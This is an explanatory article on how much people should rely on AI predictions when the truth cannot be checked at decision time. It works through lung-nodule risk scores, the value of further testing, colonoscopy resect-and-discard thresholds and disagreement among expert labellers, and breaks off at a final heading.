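# Appropriate reliance on AI predictions when the truth is not known at decision time

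## Why can an AI prediction usually not be checked when the decision is made?

People increasingly act on AI predictions. Hospitals use AI to predict whether a lump is cancer, banks to predict whether a borrower will repay, and courts to predict whether a defendant will return for trial. In each case, someone has to accept or reject the prediction, and usually they cannot find out whether it is correct until after they act on it, if ever. Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" ask how much weight people should give such predictions before they can check them, and how much they actually give them.

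Suppose a patient has a CT scan after a fall, and it shows a lung nodule, a small lump about 10 millimetres across. An AI system estimates from the scan that there is a 30% chance the nodule is cancer. The doctor has to choose between operating now and waiting a few months for another scan. Surgery would be unnecessary if the nodule is harmless, but waiting would give a cancer time to spread.

Hospitals already use software of this kind. *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool* (O'Dowd, Berovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for DOLCE, a study of one such tool at 12 English hospital trusts. The tool, from the company Optellum, scores a nodule from 1 (very probably benign) to 10 (most likely malignant). *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that scans find a nodule by accident in about 1.6 million people a year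 in the United States, and that at least 95% of nodules are benign. Doctors can monitor a nodule with repeat scans if the risk of cancer is below 5%, and the patient should go straight to surgery if it is above 65%. A patient at 30% falls between these thresholds, where guidelines differ and doctors often order more tests.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the hospital reads any figure below 65% as advice not to operate yet. The system's advice is then to wait, and that advice is right if the nodule is benign.

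### Prediction, truth and reliance

In this literature, a prediction is a system's answer to a question about a particular case. It need not concern the future. For example, "this nodule is benign" is a prediction about something already in the patient's chest. The ground truth is the correct answer used to score the prediction, in this case whether the nodule is cancer. A label is the answer that a dataset or study records and treats as the ground truth, though it can be wrong.

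A nodule's label can differ from the truth, as the DOLCE rules show. A nodule counts as malignant if a pathologist finds cancer in tissue from a biopsy or an operation within 12 months of the first scan. It counts as benign if the tissue shows no cancer, or if scans over 12 months show that the nodule has disappeared or stayed stable. "Stable" means a volume below 125% of the original, so a nodule that has grown by a fifth counts as benign. That threshold may be a sensible allowance for measurement error, but it is a convention, and a slow-growing cancer could fall below it. Some patients cannot have a biopsy. If their doctors think cancer very likely and treat it as such, O'Dowd and colleagues class the case as "probable malignant" and plan to run the analysis with and without the "probable" cases. Biopsies can also miss cancer. Gupta and colleagues give current methods a sensitivity of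 70–90%, which means that they miss between one and three of every ten lung cancers.

Reliance is what the doctor does with the prediction. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, states that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". The two often go together, but operators may trust a machine and still not use it because they have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option available. A hospital therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust to find out whether its doctors rely on the software. The DOLCE design comes closer to measuring reliance. Clinicians first record what they would do without the score,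 then see the score and record what they would have done with it. If a doctor moves from "operate" to "wait" after seeing a low score, that change is reliance, at least in the recorded answers.

Over-reliance means following the system too much, and under-reliance means following it too little. Lee and See call similar failures misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. What counts as "too much" depends on the standard used to judge reliance.

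### The usual definition of appropriate reliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the strictest definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people should follow an AI recommendation when it is correct and override it when it is not. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found the terminology still fragmented. But they start from much the same definition, in which accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

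When the system advises waiting in the clinic, the doctor following that rule should wait if the advice is right, and it is right if the nodule is benign. The doctor therefore has to find out whether the nodule is benign before applying the rule, and by then no longer needs the system. The same problem arises with any yes-or-no question, because knowing whether the given answer is correct is the same as knowing the answer.

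Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the example of a maze. Finding a way through takes a long search, but anyone can trace a path that the computer has drawn and see that it reaches the exit. The definition of appropriate reliance is quite usable in such tasks, but Fok and Weld point out that the tasks researchers usually study, including medical ones, are rarely like this.

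The other way is to settle for partial knowledge. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. Suppose a radiologist has learned that the software tends to mistake old scars for tumours. That radiologist can discriminate, meaning tell some of the cases where the system is right from some where it is wrong, without knowing the answer in every case. This skill is worth training, but it only lets the radiologist conclude that the system is probably wrong, while the definition depends on whether it is actually wrong. If the errors are random, the radiologist can't draw even that conclusion.

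The definition is best suited to scoring experiments afterward, when the researcher has an answer key that the participants never saw. It gives almost no guidance to someone who has to decide before the answer is known. Fok and Weld argue that it is also a poor way to score decisions, because people lose marks for bad luck.

### Why the answer is missing

The simplest reason is that the outcome has not happened yet. When a bank's model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, or a tool predicts whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release, nobody can yet know whether the prediction is right. Reading the file more carefully cannot confirm either prediction. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical contents, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. Part of what decides the outcome, such as a layoff or an illness, is in neither file, and some of it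 no one could have known at the time.

The nodule is different because the patient already either has cancer or does not, and a pathologist could probably tell which from a tissue sample. But most patients never have a biopsy, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* notes, and Gupta and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor advisable to biopsy every nodule. Without tissue, doctors have to infer the answer from how the nodule behaves over time. *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool* allows 12 months for this, while *Classification of Pulmonary Nodules in 2-[18F]FDG PET/CT Images* required at least two years without growth for solid nodules measured by their diameter. Some patients also stop coming to follow-up. MIT Sloan Management Review describes one who never returns to the clinic, so the diagnosis looks correct in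 the records even though the patient got sicker and went to another doctor.

Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. If a risk tool predicts that the defendant will not appear and the judge orders detention, the prediction can never be checked. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are recorded in only some cases because of an earlier decision. Selective labels distort any later attempt to measure how good the tool is. In medicine, when doctors treat a suspected lung cancer with radiotherapy because a biopsy is not possible, there may never be a tissue result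 to show whether it was cancer.

Experts also disagree about the right answer to some questions. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five readers, three of them still in training, recommended follow-up for patients with nodules that look partly or wholly hazy on a scan. When the readers were compared two at a time, their recommendations differed in 234 of 600 pairs (39%). The chest radiologists agreed with each other more than the trainees did, though far from perfectly. Whether a nodule is cancerous is at least a matter of fact, but some other questions may have no such fact behind them. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that specialists have no single accepted method for judging where a brain tumour ends. It also raises the question of whether a correct prediction about a job candidate is one that the candidate will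 pass all the interviews or one that the candidate will perform well for years afterwards. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. If someone asks a language model whether to move closer to an ailing parent, no later event will show the recommendation to be correct in the way that a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis.

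The last and most ordinary reason is that other people know the answer but the user does not, which is why the user asked. Most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, according to figures cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The paper also warns that in many domains people may never learn what the correct answer was. A tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit could in principle look up the law, but a tenant who could read the statute with confidence would probably not have asked. One who gives up the deposit on bad advice may never find out that the advice was bad.

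A single case can involve several of these reasons, but each leaves different options. If the truth exists but no one has checked it, someone can pay to have it checked. If it lies in the future, no one can know it yet, and the bank can only improve its estimate. If the decision will prevent anyone from observing the outcome, the only way to learn it is to decide differently, for instance by releasing a defendant whom the tool classifies as risky. And if there is no settled answer, whether the system was right may be the wrong question to ask about its advice.

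### Average accuracy, the odds in this case, and the fact

People tend to confuse three things when they discuss whether an AI system is "accurate": how well the system does on average over many cases, the probability that a particular prediction is right, and whether that prediction is in fact right. The first two can be estimated before the decision, but checking the third requires the truth, which is not yet known.

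Vendors advertise average performance, often as an AUC (area under the curve). For a nodule tool, this is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *Pulmonary nodules* cites a meta-analysis that put the AUC of a family of such models at about 0.91, while warning of a high risk of bias in the underlying studies. An AUC of 0.91 describes how well the scores rank patients, and does not mean that 91% of the predictions are right. It also depends on labels that are partly a matter of convention, as the DOLCE rules show.

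The share of predictions that are right is a more direct measure, but it can also mislead. Imagine 1,000 patients with nodules. The system gives 900 of them a 1% chance of cancer and the other 100 a 30% chance. If these probabilities exactly match the actual frequencies, 9 patients in the large group and 30 in the small one have cancer. Since no score reaches 65%, the system advises waiting for all 1,000, and it is right about 961 of them. The hospital can truthfully report an accuracy of 96%. But the patient from the opening example is in the group of 100, where the same advice is right only 70% of the time. A doctor could easily make the serious mistake of applying the 96% to this patient.

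So the figure to use is 70%, provided the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To test calibration, researchers collect many past patients who received a score of about 30% and count how many turned out to have cancer. A single patient's outcome cannot show that the 30% was wrong, even if this nodule proves malignant, because three in ten such patients were expected to have cancer.

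The probability also depends on what one knows. A doctor who finds a forgotten scan from six years ago showing the same nodule at the same size should lower the estimate well below 30%, even though the nodule itself has not changed. The software's estimate of 30% was not necessarily a mistake, since it was made without that scan. Better information moves the probability towards 0 or 100%, but the doctor knows whether the system was right only when the probability reaches one of them.

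Good probabilities therefore do not fix the problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) points out that when a person and an AI system disagree, going with the more confident of the two is rational if both are well calibrated, but it sometimes still leads to the wrong answer. In one of the experiments, helping people calibrate their confidence in themselves reduced their errors when the system's confidence matched its correctness in the case at hand, and increased their errors when it did not. Such mismatches are unavoidable even if the system is well calibrated, because 30 out of every 100 predictions that deserve 70% confidence are wrong.

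### Finding out more

The doctor can consider more than the AI's 30% prediction when deciding about the patient. People have three ways to get closer to the truth before they decide, but each has a drawback.

Doctors can examine the case further, which researchers call verification when it establishes whether the particular answer is correct. In a pilot that Guy's and St Thomas' (2026) announced in January, Optellum's software identifies the higher-risk lung nodules, and a robotic instrument then takes a tissue sample where doctors need one, from nodules as small as 6 millimetres. The hospital trust says that a single 30-minute biopsy could replace weeks of repeat scans and procedures for many patients. But a biopsy is invasive, and most nodules are harmless. Gupta and colleagues say that unnecessary biopsies are costly and stressful and can cause injury, and they attribute about 40% of the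 total cost of lung cancer care to benign nodules.

They can ask experts. A second radiologist's opinion costs less than a biopsy and does the patient no physical harm, but it takes time from a service that, in Britain at least, already cannot meet demand. The second radiologist also has to judge without a tissue sample. Given how often the five readers differed over hazy nodules, the doctor may end up with two conflicting opinions.

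A doctor can also consult past data to see how often the system was right about similar patients, but someone has to collect that data first. The DOLCE team planned to spend a year recruiting 2,000 patients and another year following them to learn whether their nodules were cancerous. Such a study gives a better estimate of the odds for a group, but it doesn't show which patients with a predicted risk of 30% have cancer.

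## What does a further examination cost, and when is it worth it?

The doctor would learn much more about the lung nodule from a biopsy than from the AI system's prediction of 30%, but has to decide whether to order one without knowing what it will show. The biopsy makes sense only if its result could change the treatment and that possibility is worth more than the biopsy costs.

### What checking costs

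Money is the easiest cost to count. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, AI developers would need an enormous investment to get a biopsy result for every patient in their training data, and even a panel of experts can be expensive and slow. Patients also have to wait for the result, possibly while a tumour grows, and some tests can injure or kill them. In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) considers patients who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Venography, the most reliable test for such clots at the time, gives a nearly certain answer, but Habbema assumes that it kills 0.2% of patients.

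Checks also take up staff time. A junior doctor who is unsure about an X-ray at night can phone a senior colleague, who has to interrupt other work or wake up. Checking can also use up the time the hospital hoped to save with AI. If a hospital buys software to spare its laboratory some work but still sends every sample there, the laboratory has as much to do as before. An explanation that made the system's answers quicker to check would save some of this time.

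### What a test result is worth

Ronald Howard set out the standard way to price information in a 1966 paper on decision theory. Suppose a builder is bidding for a contract, and someone offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The builder should pay no more than the expected profit with that knowledge minus the expected profit without it. If the builder would make the same bid whatever the answer, the information is worth nothing. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who is always right, so his method gives the most that any real informant could be worth.

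The same sum works for a doctor who wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible:

*value of a test = expected loss of the best choice without the test − expected loss if the doctor sees the result before choosing*

The cost of the test itself then has to come off this value.

For the nodule, suppose a missed cancer is a loss of 100 units and needless surgery a loss of 20. These numbers are invented and include everything that matters to the patient, not just money. At a 30% chance of cancer, waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Surgery is needless if the nodule is benign, which has a 70% chance, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14. A doctor who had to choose immediately should therefore operate, even though the nodule is probably benign. The hospital derived the opposite advice from its 65% rule. The guidelines' threshold for immediate surgery can be that high because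 doctors can order more tests for patients below it.

A perfect test would prevent both mistakes and reduce the expected loss from 14 to 0, so it is worth at most 14 units. A more realistic biopsy might find 90% of cancers and never give a false alarm. With a 30% chance of cancer, this leaves a 3% chance of a missed cancer and an expected loss of 3, so the biopsy is worth 11 units.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other patients:

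| Chance of cancer | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from surgery | Value of a perfect test | Value of the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| 17% (one in six) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Testing is most useful when the chance of cancer is one in six, because waiting and surgery are then equally bad and the doctor can use the result to choose between them. It is less useful at 50%, even though the doctor is more uncertain then about whether the nodule is cancer, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to test.

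At 80% risk, the biopsy is worth nothing because the doctor would operate whatever the result. If it finds no cancer, the risk falls only to about 29%, because the biopsy misses some cancers, and surgery is still the better choice. With these costs, the same is true for every patient whose risk is above two in three.

### Testing thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer turned this kind of reasoning into a rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only if the probability lies between the two. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

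Habbema's blood-clot example shows where such thresholds come from. Habbema estimates that 10% of patients with a clot die without treatment, and 2% die with anti-clotting drugs. The drugs also cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients who have no clot. Treatment therefore lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points for a patient with a clot and raises it by 1 point for a patient without one. If *p* is the probability of a clot, the benefit and the harm balance when 8 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* is one in nine, or about 11%. Without a further test, doctors should treat patients whose probability of a clot is above 11% and not treat those below it.

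Venography is another option, with its own 0.2% risk of death. It is better than doing nothing when 8 × *p* is more than 0.2, which means *p* is above 2.5%. It is better than immediate treatment when 1 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.2, which means *p* is below 80%. The test is therefore worth doing when *p* is between 2.5% and 80%, even though it kills one patient in 500. If it were free and harmless, it would be worth doing whenever there was any doubt about the diagnosis.

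Suppose a biopsy of the nodule costs 5 units in money, discomfort and risk. It is then worth doing if the probability of cancer is between about 6% and 50%. The patient at 30% should have it, because the total expected loss is 8 (5 for the biopsy and 3 for the cancers it misses), compared with 14 without it. The patient at 2% should not, because even a perfect test would reduce the expected loss by only 2. If the nodule were hard to reach and the biopsy cost 12 units, the patient at 30% should go straight to surgery.

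Thresholds like these are less exact than they look, because they depend on a judgment about how much worse a missed cancer is than needless surgery, and two patients could reasonably disagree about that. Habbema recommends repeating the calculation with a range of assumptions. For example, if the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the harm of treating a patient without one, the 11% threshold could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. When a patient's probability falls within that range, other considerations should carry more weight.

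Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* finds a problem in Pauker and Kassirer's model, which treats a test as either positive or negative, with fixed error rates. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A doctor who ignores this will undervalue the test and order it too rarely.

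A probability from an AI system can also be wrong. The calculation for the nodule assumes that the 30% is correct. If half of the patients with that score actually have cancer, the biopsy is worth 5 units instead of 11, which barely covers its cost.

### Checking every case, none, or some

A hospital has to make this choice for thousands of patients, so it needs a policy. Take again the 1,000 patients of whom 900 have a 1% chance of cancer and 100 a 30% chance, and suppose that the probabilities are accurate. The hospital could biopsy no one and choose between waiting and surgery on the score alone. It could biopsy everyone, or only the 100 patients whose risk is close enough to the point where the decision changes. With the costs used above, the expected results are:

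| Policy | Biopsies | Missed cancers | Needless operations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check no one | 0 | 9 | 70 | 2,300 |
| Check everyone | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0 | 5,390 |
| Check only the 100 at 30% | 100 | 12 | 0 | 1,700 |

Checking everyone is by far the worst policy here, although it misses the fewest cancers, so a hospital that cared only about missed cancers would choose it. Selective checking has the lowest total, but it misses 12 cancers, three more than checking no one. Checking no one misses fewer because the hospital then operates on all 100 higher-risk patients, which catches every cancer among them but results in 70 needless operations.

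Nine of those 12 cancers are in patients to whom the system confidently gave a 1% chance of cancer. Selective checking cannot catch these errors because no one checks the confident cases. If the 1% figure is accurate, it is reasonable to accept these missed cancers, because biopsies for all 900 patients would cost 4,500 units and prevent losses of only 810.

The policy is much more dangerous if the system is confidently wrong about a whole type of case. For example, 50 of the 900 patients might have an unusual kind of nodule that was rare in the training data. If their real risk is 30%, not 1%, the low-risk group contains about 23 cancers instead of 9, and the hospital biopsies none of them. Because the hospital uses the system's scores to decide whom to biopsy, a wrongly low score also prevents the biopsy that would reveal the error.

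Checking a small random sample of the confident cases would not help much. Among 50 randomly chosen low-risk patients, the hospital should expect 1.3 cancers if the problem exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, which are too close to tell apart. Telling them apart would take hundreds of biopsies, nearly all on healthy people. Following the low-risk patients with repeat scans would be slower, but much easier to justify.

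### Fewer scans in a wrist-injury study

People who trust an AI system may order fewer further tests, and hospitals can easily count that as a benefit. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, Keller, Rohner and Honigmann (2024) gave 22 junior doctors at a Swiss hospital 20 simulated cases of wrist injury, half of them with a fracture near the wrist. Twelve of the doctors had an AI tool that marked any such fracture on the X-ray with a box, and ten worked without it. The researchers asked them all to imagine being alone on a night shift. In each case the doctors could order a CT scan before making a diagnosis, or consult a senior physician, which meant that the experimenter told them the correct answer.

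Doctors with AI support ordered CT scans in 14% of cases, compared with 28% for those without. They also consulted a senior physician less often (11% compared with 21%), though in a study this small that difference could easily be due to chance. When doctors made a diagnosis without a CT scan or a senior physician, those with AI support were always right, and those without it were right 92% of the time.

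Keller and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the tool halved the need for additional CT scans. They measured how many scans the doctors ordered, which can differ from how many they needed. The study also could not detect over-reliance, because the tool was right in all 20 cases. A doctor who followed it blindly would have scored perfectly, and every scan that a doctor skipped because of it appears unnecessary. Keller and colleagues had told the doctors that the tool was 98.5% accurate. A tool that accurate gets 20 cases in a row right about three times in four, so the perfect run is unremarkable.

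In real use the tool would sometimes miss a fracture. In earlier tests it found 98.7% of fractures and correctly cleared 98.7% of the other wrists. If half of the patients have a fracture, as in the study, about 1.3% of those without a box on their X-ray have a fracture. For a doctor with no other information, skipping the scan for these patients is sound as long as a missed fracture is less than about 77 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. That may well be true of many patients. But the 1.3% is an average, and the tool is probably wrong more often on difficult X-rays, where a scan is most useful. The study doesn't show whether the doctors would still have ordered scans for those.

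Another reason for caution is that the doctors in the AI group happened to have much more clinical experience (45 months on average against 25), which could by itself explain some of the difference in scans ordered. They also chose the correct treatment about as often as the others (52% against 50%). Doctors still have to interpret a scan, and those who ordered one got the diagnosis right only 72% of the time with AI and 77% without, probably in part because "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer.

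### Resect and discard

Colonoscopy is a more developed example because medical societies have set in advance how accurate a prediction must be before doctors can skip the check. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths on its lining. Some, called adenomas, can develop into cancer, while others, such as most hyperplastic polyps, are harmless. Doctors normally send the removed polyps to a laboratory, where a pathologist determines their type. The result helps doctors decide when the patient should come back.

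This is a lot of work for little benefit when the polyps are tiny. Polyps of 5 millimetres or less make up as many as 60% of all polyps, and roughly one in 3,000 of them contains cancer, according to *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy position statement by Houwen, Hassan and colleagues. Under a policy called "resect and discard", the doctor judges the type of a tiny polyp from the camera image, removes the polyp and throws it away. Under a bolder policy, "leave in situ", the doctor doesn't remove tiny polyps in the last part of the bowel if they look harmless. An AI system that classifies polyps on the screen could help with both.

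Misjudging a polyp matters less if the doctor has already removed it. If the doctor discards an adenoma as harmless, the patient may come back too late for the next colonoscopy, but an adenoma left in place can keep growing. For resect and discard, Houwen and colleagues therefore require a sensitivity (the share of adenomas and similar growths that the doctor or system recognises) of at least 80% and a specificity (the share of harmless polyps recognised as harmless) of at least 80%. For leaving polyps in place, they require a sensitivity of at least 90%.

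The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy bases its thresholds more directly on the decision. According to *ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015), doctors may discard tiny polyps if the resulting follow-up dates agree with those based on laboratory analysis at least 90% of the time. They may leave polyps in place if the method has a negative predictive value of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten polyps it classes as non-adenomas are in fact non-adenomas. Both societies count only judgments made with high confidence.

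The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. In a simulation that Houwen and colleagues cite, a doctor or AI system correctly classified 80% of tiny adenomas and 80% of tiny hyperplastic polyps. The follow-up dates were right for 95% of patients under European guidelines, but for only 80% under American ones. The error rate was acceptable only under the European guidelines, because fewer errors led to a wrong date under their follow-up rules.

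Houwen and colleagues list models that estimate the savings at €6, $25 and $174 per person screened. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Gastrointestinal Diseases* reports that the $25 estimate would amount to $33 million a year in the United States. The model with the $174 estimate also predicted about one missed cancer for every 8,000 people, which works out to a saving of roughly $1.4 million for each missed cancer. Deciding whether that saving justifies a missed cancer takes the same kind of judgment as setting a missed cancer at 100 units and needless surgery at 20.

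Laboratory analysis is also less reliable than it seems. Houwen and colleagues suggest assuming that pathologists get the polyp type wrong about 10% of the time, and note that even expert centres lose or destroy up to 10% of polyps after removing them. These errors and losses lower the value of sending polyps to the laboratory. They also complicate every study of the AI systems, since the studies use the laboratory result as the label.

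### Do AI systems meet the standards?

Some doctors can do this without AI. The 2015 American review found that experts met both American thresholds when they used narrow-band imaging, a light that brings out blood vessels, and were confident in their judgment. Results are weaker in ordinary practice, where *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* cites a large trial in British community hospitals that found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 74%. The hope was that AI would bring other doctors up to the experts' level.

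The evidence so far is mostly disappointing. Hassan, Maselli and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy for colorectal polyps*, pooled earlier studies and found slightly fewer wrong diagnoses with AI support, but judged that it neither helped nor harmed the strategy as a whole. Hassan and Repici (2024), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ*, reached the same conclusion about leaving polyps in place. Doctors would have wrongly left about 8% of the adenomas and similar growths with or without AI. However, the studies only simulated the decision, and doctors might be more or less careful if no laboratory were going to check their work.

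*Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* concludes that AI can help to characterise polyps but is not yet ready to determine whether doctors should remove them. Two studies from 2026 support that caution. *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 doctors who examined 1,827 tiny polyps in routine practice. The doctors recognised 85.6% of adenomas with AI and 83.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI output alone recognised only 76.1%, below even the more lenient European standard. The doctors often chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups of cases may have differed, but there is little sign that the AI helped them.

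Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, tested the AI system GI Genius at four Danish centres. On 184 tiny polyps in the last part of the bowel, its sensitivity was high enough at 93%, but its specificity was only 33%. It classed most of the harmless polyps as adenomas, so doctors following it would still have removed them. Of the 31 polyps it classed as harmless, 8 were adenomas, a negative predictive value of 74%, below the required 90%.

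The same product, GI Genius, had done far better in a study of 295 tiny polyps cited by Lagström and colleagues, with a specificity of 93% and a negative predictive value of nearly 98%. They also list other systems that met some or all of the standards. They suspect that mistakes by pathologists explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that passed in one study will pass with its own patients. It would have to test the system locally, continuing to send polyps to the laboratory while it does so.

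*Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* reports that hardly anyone in the United States or Europe uses resect and discard, even at academic centres where doctors exceed the societies' accuracy thresholds. The main reason is that doctors fear being sued by a patient who develops cancer and blames a discarded polyp. The laboratory report protects the doctor as well as the patient, but a calculation of the patient's expected loss leaves out the protection for the doctor.

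Discarding polyps also removes the evidence that would show whether the system is still accurate. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* argues that hospitals would then need independent reviews of the recorded images or video, but notes that no one has settled how to run such reviews or how well they match laboratory results. A hospital could instead keep sending a random share of the polyps to the laboratory. This would be easier to justify than random lung biopsies, because the doctor has already removed the polyp and testing it poses no further risk to the patient.

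## Can expert opinion or past results stand in for the truth?

When a biopsy or a laboratory test costs too much, a hospital can use expert opinion or the AI system's past results instead. Both are useful, but experts can make the same mistake, and past results may come from different patients or measure the wrong thing.

### How experts produce labels

Developers of medical AI often use doctors' opinions as labels because they can't afford anything better. The cheapest source is the diagnosis already in the patient's record. Developers can also pay doctors to judge the cases afresh, but then have to decide how to combine their opinions. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes several arrangements. The developers of a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray averaged three radiologists' estimates. For a tool that outlines brain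 tumours, one of four experts drew each outline and a specialist then corrected it. Other developers take a majority vote, or bring in a third doctor when two disagree.

Having several experts judge each case takes a lot of work, even for a fairly small test. For the evaluation set of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, five radiologists independently checked 500 X-rays for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. That required 22,500 yes-or-no judgments.

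Developers sometimes also simplify the experts' task, which can make the labels worse. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a breast cancer tool whose developers asked a panel of radiologists to judge each case from a single mammogram, the same image that the AI system received. The tool outperformed every expert in the test. But radiologists normally compare a mammogram with earlier images and consider the patient's history, and Lebovitz and colleagues report that the profession regards skipping the earlier images as malpractice. The test therefore compared the tool with radiologists working below their usual standard.

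### When the experts disagree

When five experts split three to two, the usual practice is to record the majority answer as the label and discard the vote split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how this distorts scores in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They assume that if three of five experts gave the majority answer, another expert has a 60% chance of giving it too. That expert should therefore score about 60% on such cases, compared with 50% for random guessing on yes-or-no questions. On 100 such cases, the expert's chance of scoring 80% or more is about one in 60,000.

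Three more radiologists had also read the CheXpert X-rays, so Elangovan and colleagues could test the prediction. These radiologists matched the label 95% of the time when the original five were unanimous, and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. The results for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, show what this does to a comparison with AI:

| Vote of the five labellers | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
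|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

Radiologists were far better than these two models (since replaced by newer ones) on X-rays with a unanimous label, but barely better on disputed ones. A test made up mostly of disputed X-rays would therefore have suggested that the models were almost as good as radiologists. Disputed cases can even reverse a ranking, as when the older Gemini 2.5 did better than Gemini 3 on them but worse on the unanimous ones.

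Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is good advice, but they go a little far in suggesting that experts become indistinguishable from guessers, which is strictly true only if the experts split evenly. If they split three to two, an expert can expect to score 12 on 20 cases, and a guesser has about a one in four chance of doing at least that well. On 100 cases the expert's expected score is 60, and the guesser's chance of reaching it is only about 3%.

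A more serious problem is that the majority may be wrong. Suppose five equally good experts judge a case independently and split three to two. Two votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right only as often as a single expert. If that is 60% of the time, a perfect system would also score 60% on such cases, because it would disagree with the majority's label whenever that label was wrong. Scores on disputed cases can therefore make an excellent system look worse than it is, or a poor one look better. Scoring systems only on unanimous cases avoids this, but those are mostly the easy ones, and doctors want help with the hard ones.

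### Five tools that disappointed a hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers (most of them practising radiologists) decide whether to adopt five AI tools. The developers had reported impressive results, including an AUC of 0.989 for the bone-age tool and one of 0.93 for the mammogram tool, which was 0.11 better than radiologists. The managers chose experts from their own staff to label local cases, then compared the tools' outputs with those labels. None of the five tools met expectations, and one manager complained that the brain-tumour tool's outline included half the scalp.

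The managers first suspected the tools and then began to doubt their own labels. When they put one of the hospital's tumour outlines on a screen, they could not agree whether it was good, because specialists use several methods that give different outlines. A radiologist working on the bone-age pilot admitted having "no idea how good we are".

A pilot of this kind cannot show on its own that the tools failed. A tool that disagrees with the hospital's experts may be making mistakes, or it may have learned from experts elsewhere who follow a different convention. At this hospital, for example, managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" for the tool that picks out urgent chest X-rays, because that suited how they wanted to sort the queue. An outline that includes the scalp is wrong by any convention, but a bone age that differs from the experts' by six months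 may be correct under another convention.

The managers still had to decide whether to use the tools. They moved ahead with the bone-age and brain-tumour tools partly because their existing methods were poor. They also moved ahead with the chest tool, because they wanted it only for sorting the queue, where a false alarm does little harm. They were unsure about the two breast cancer tools, where a mistake would matter more and the benefit was unclear.

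### Estimating accuracy from agreement

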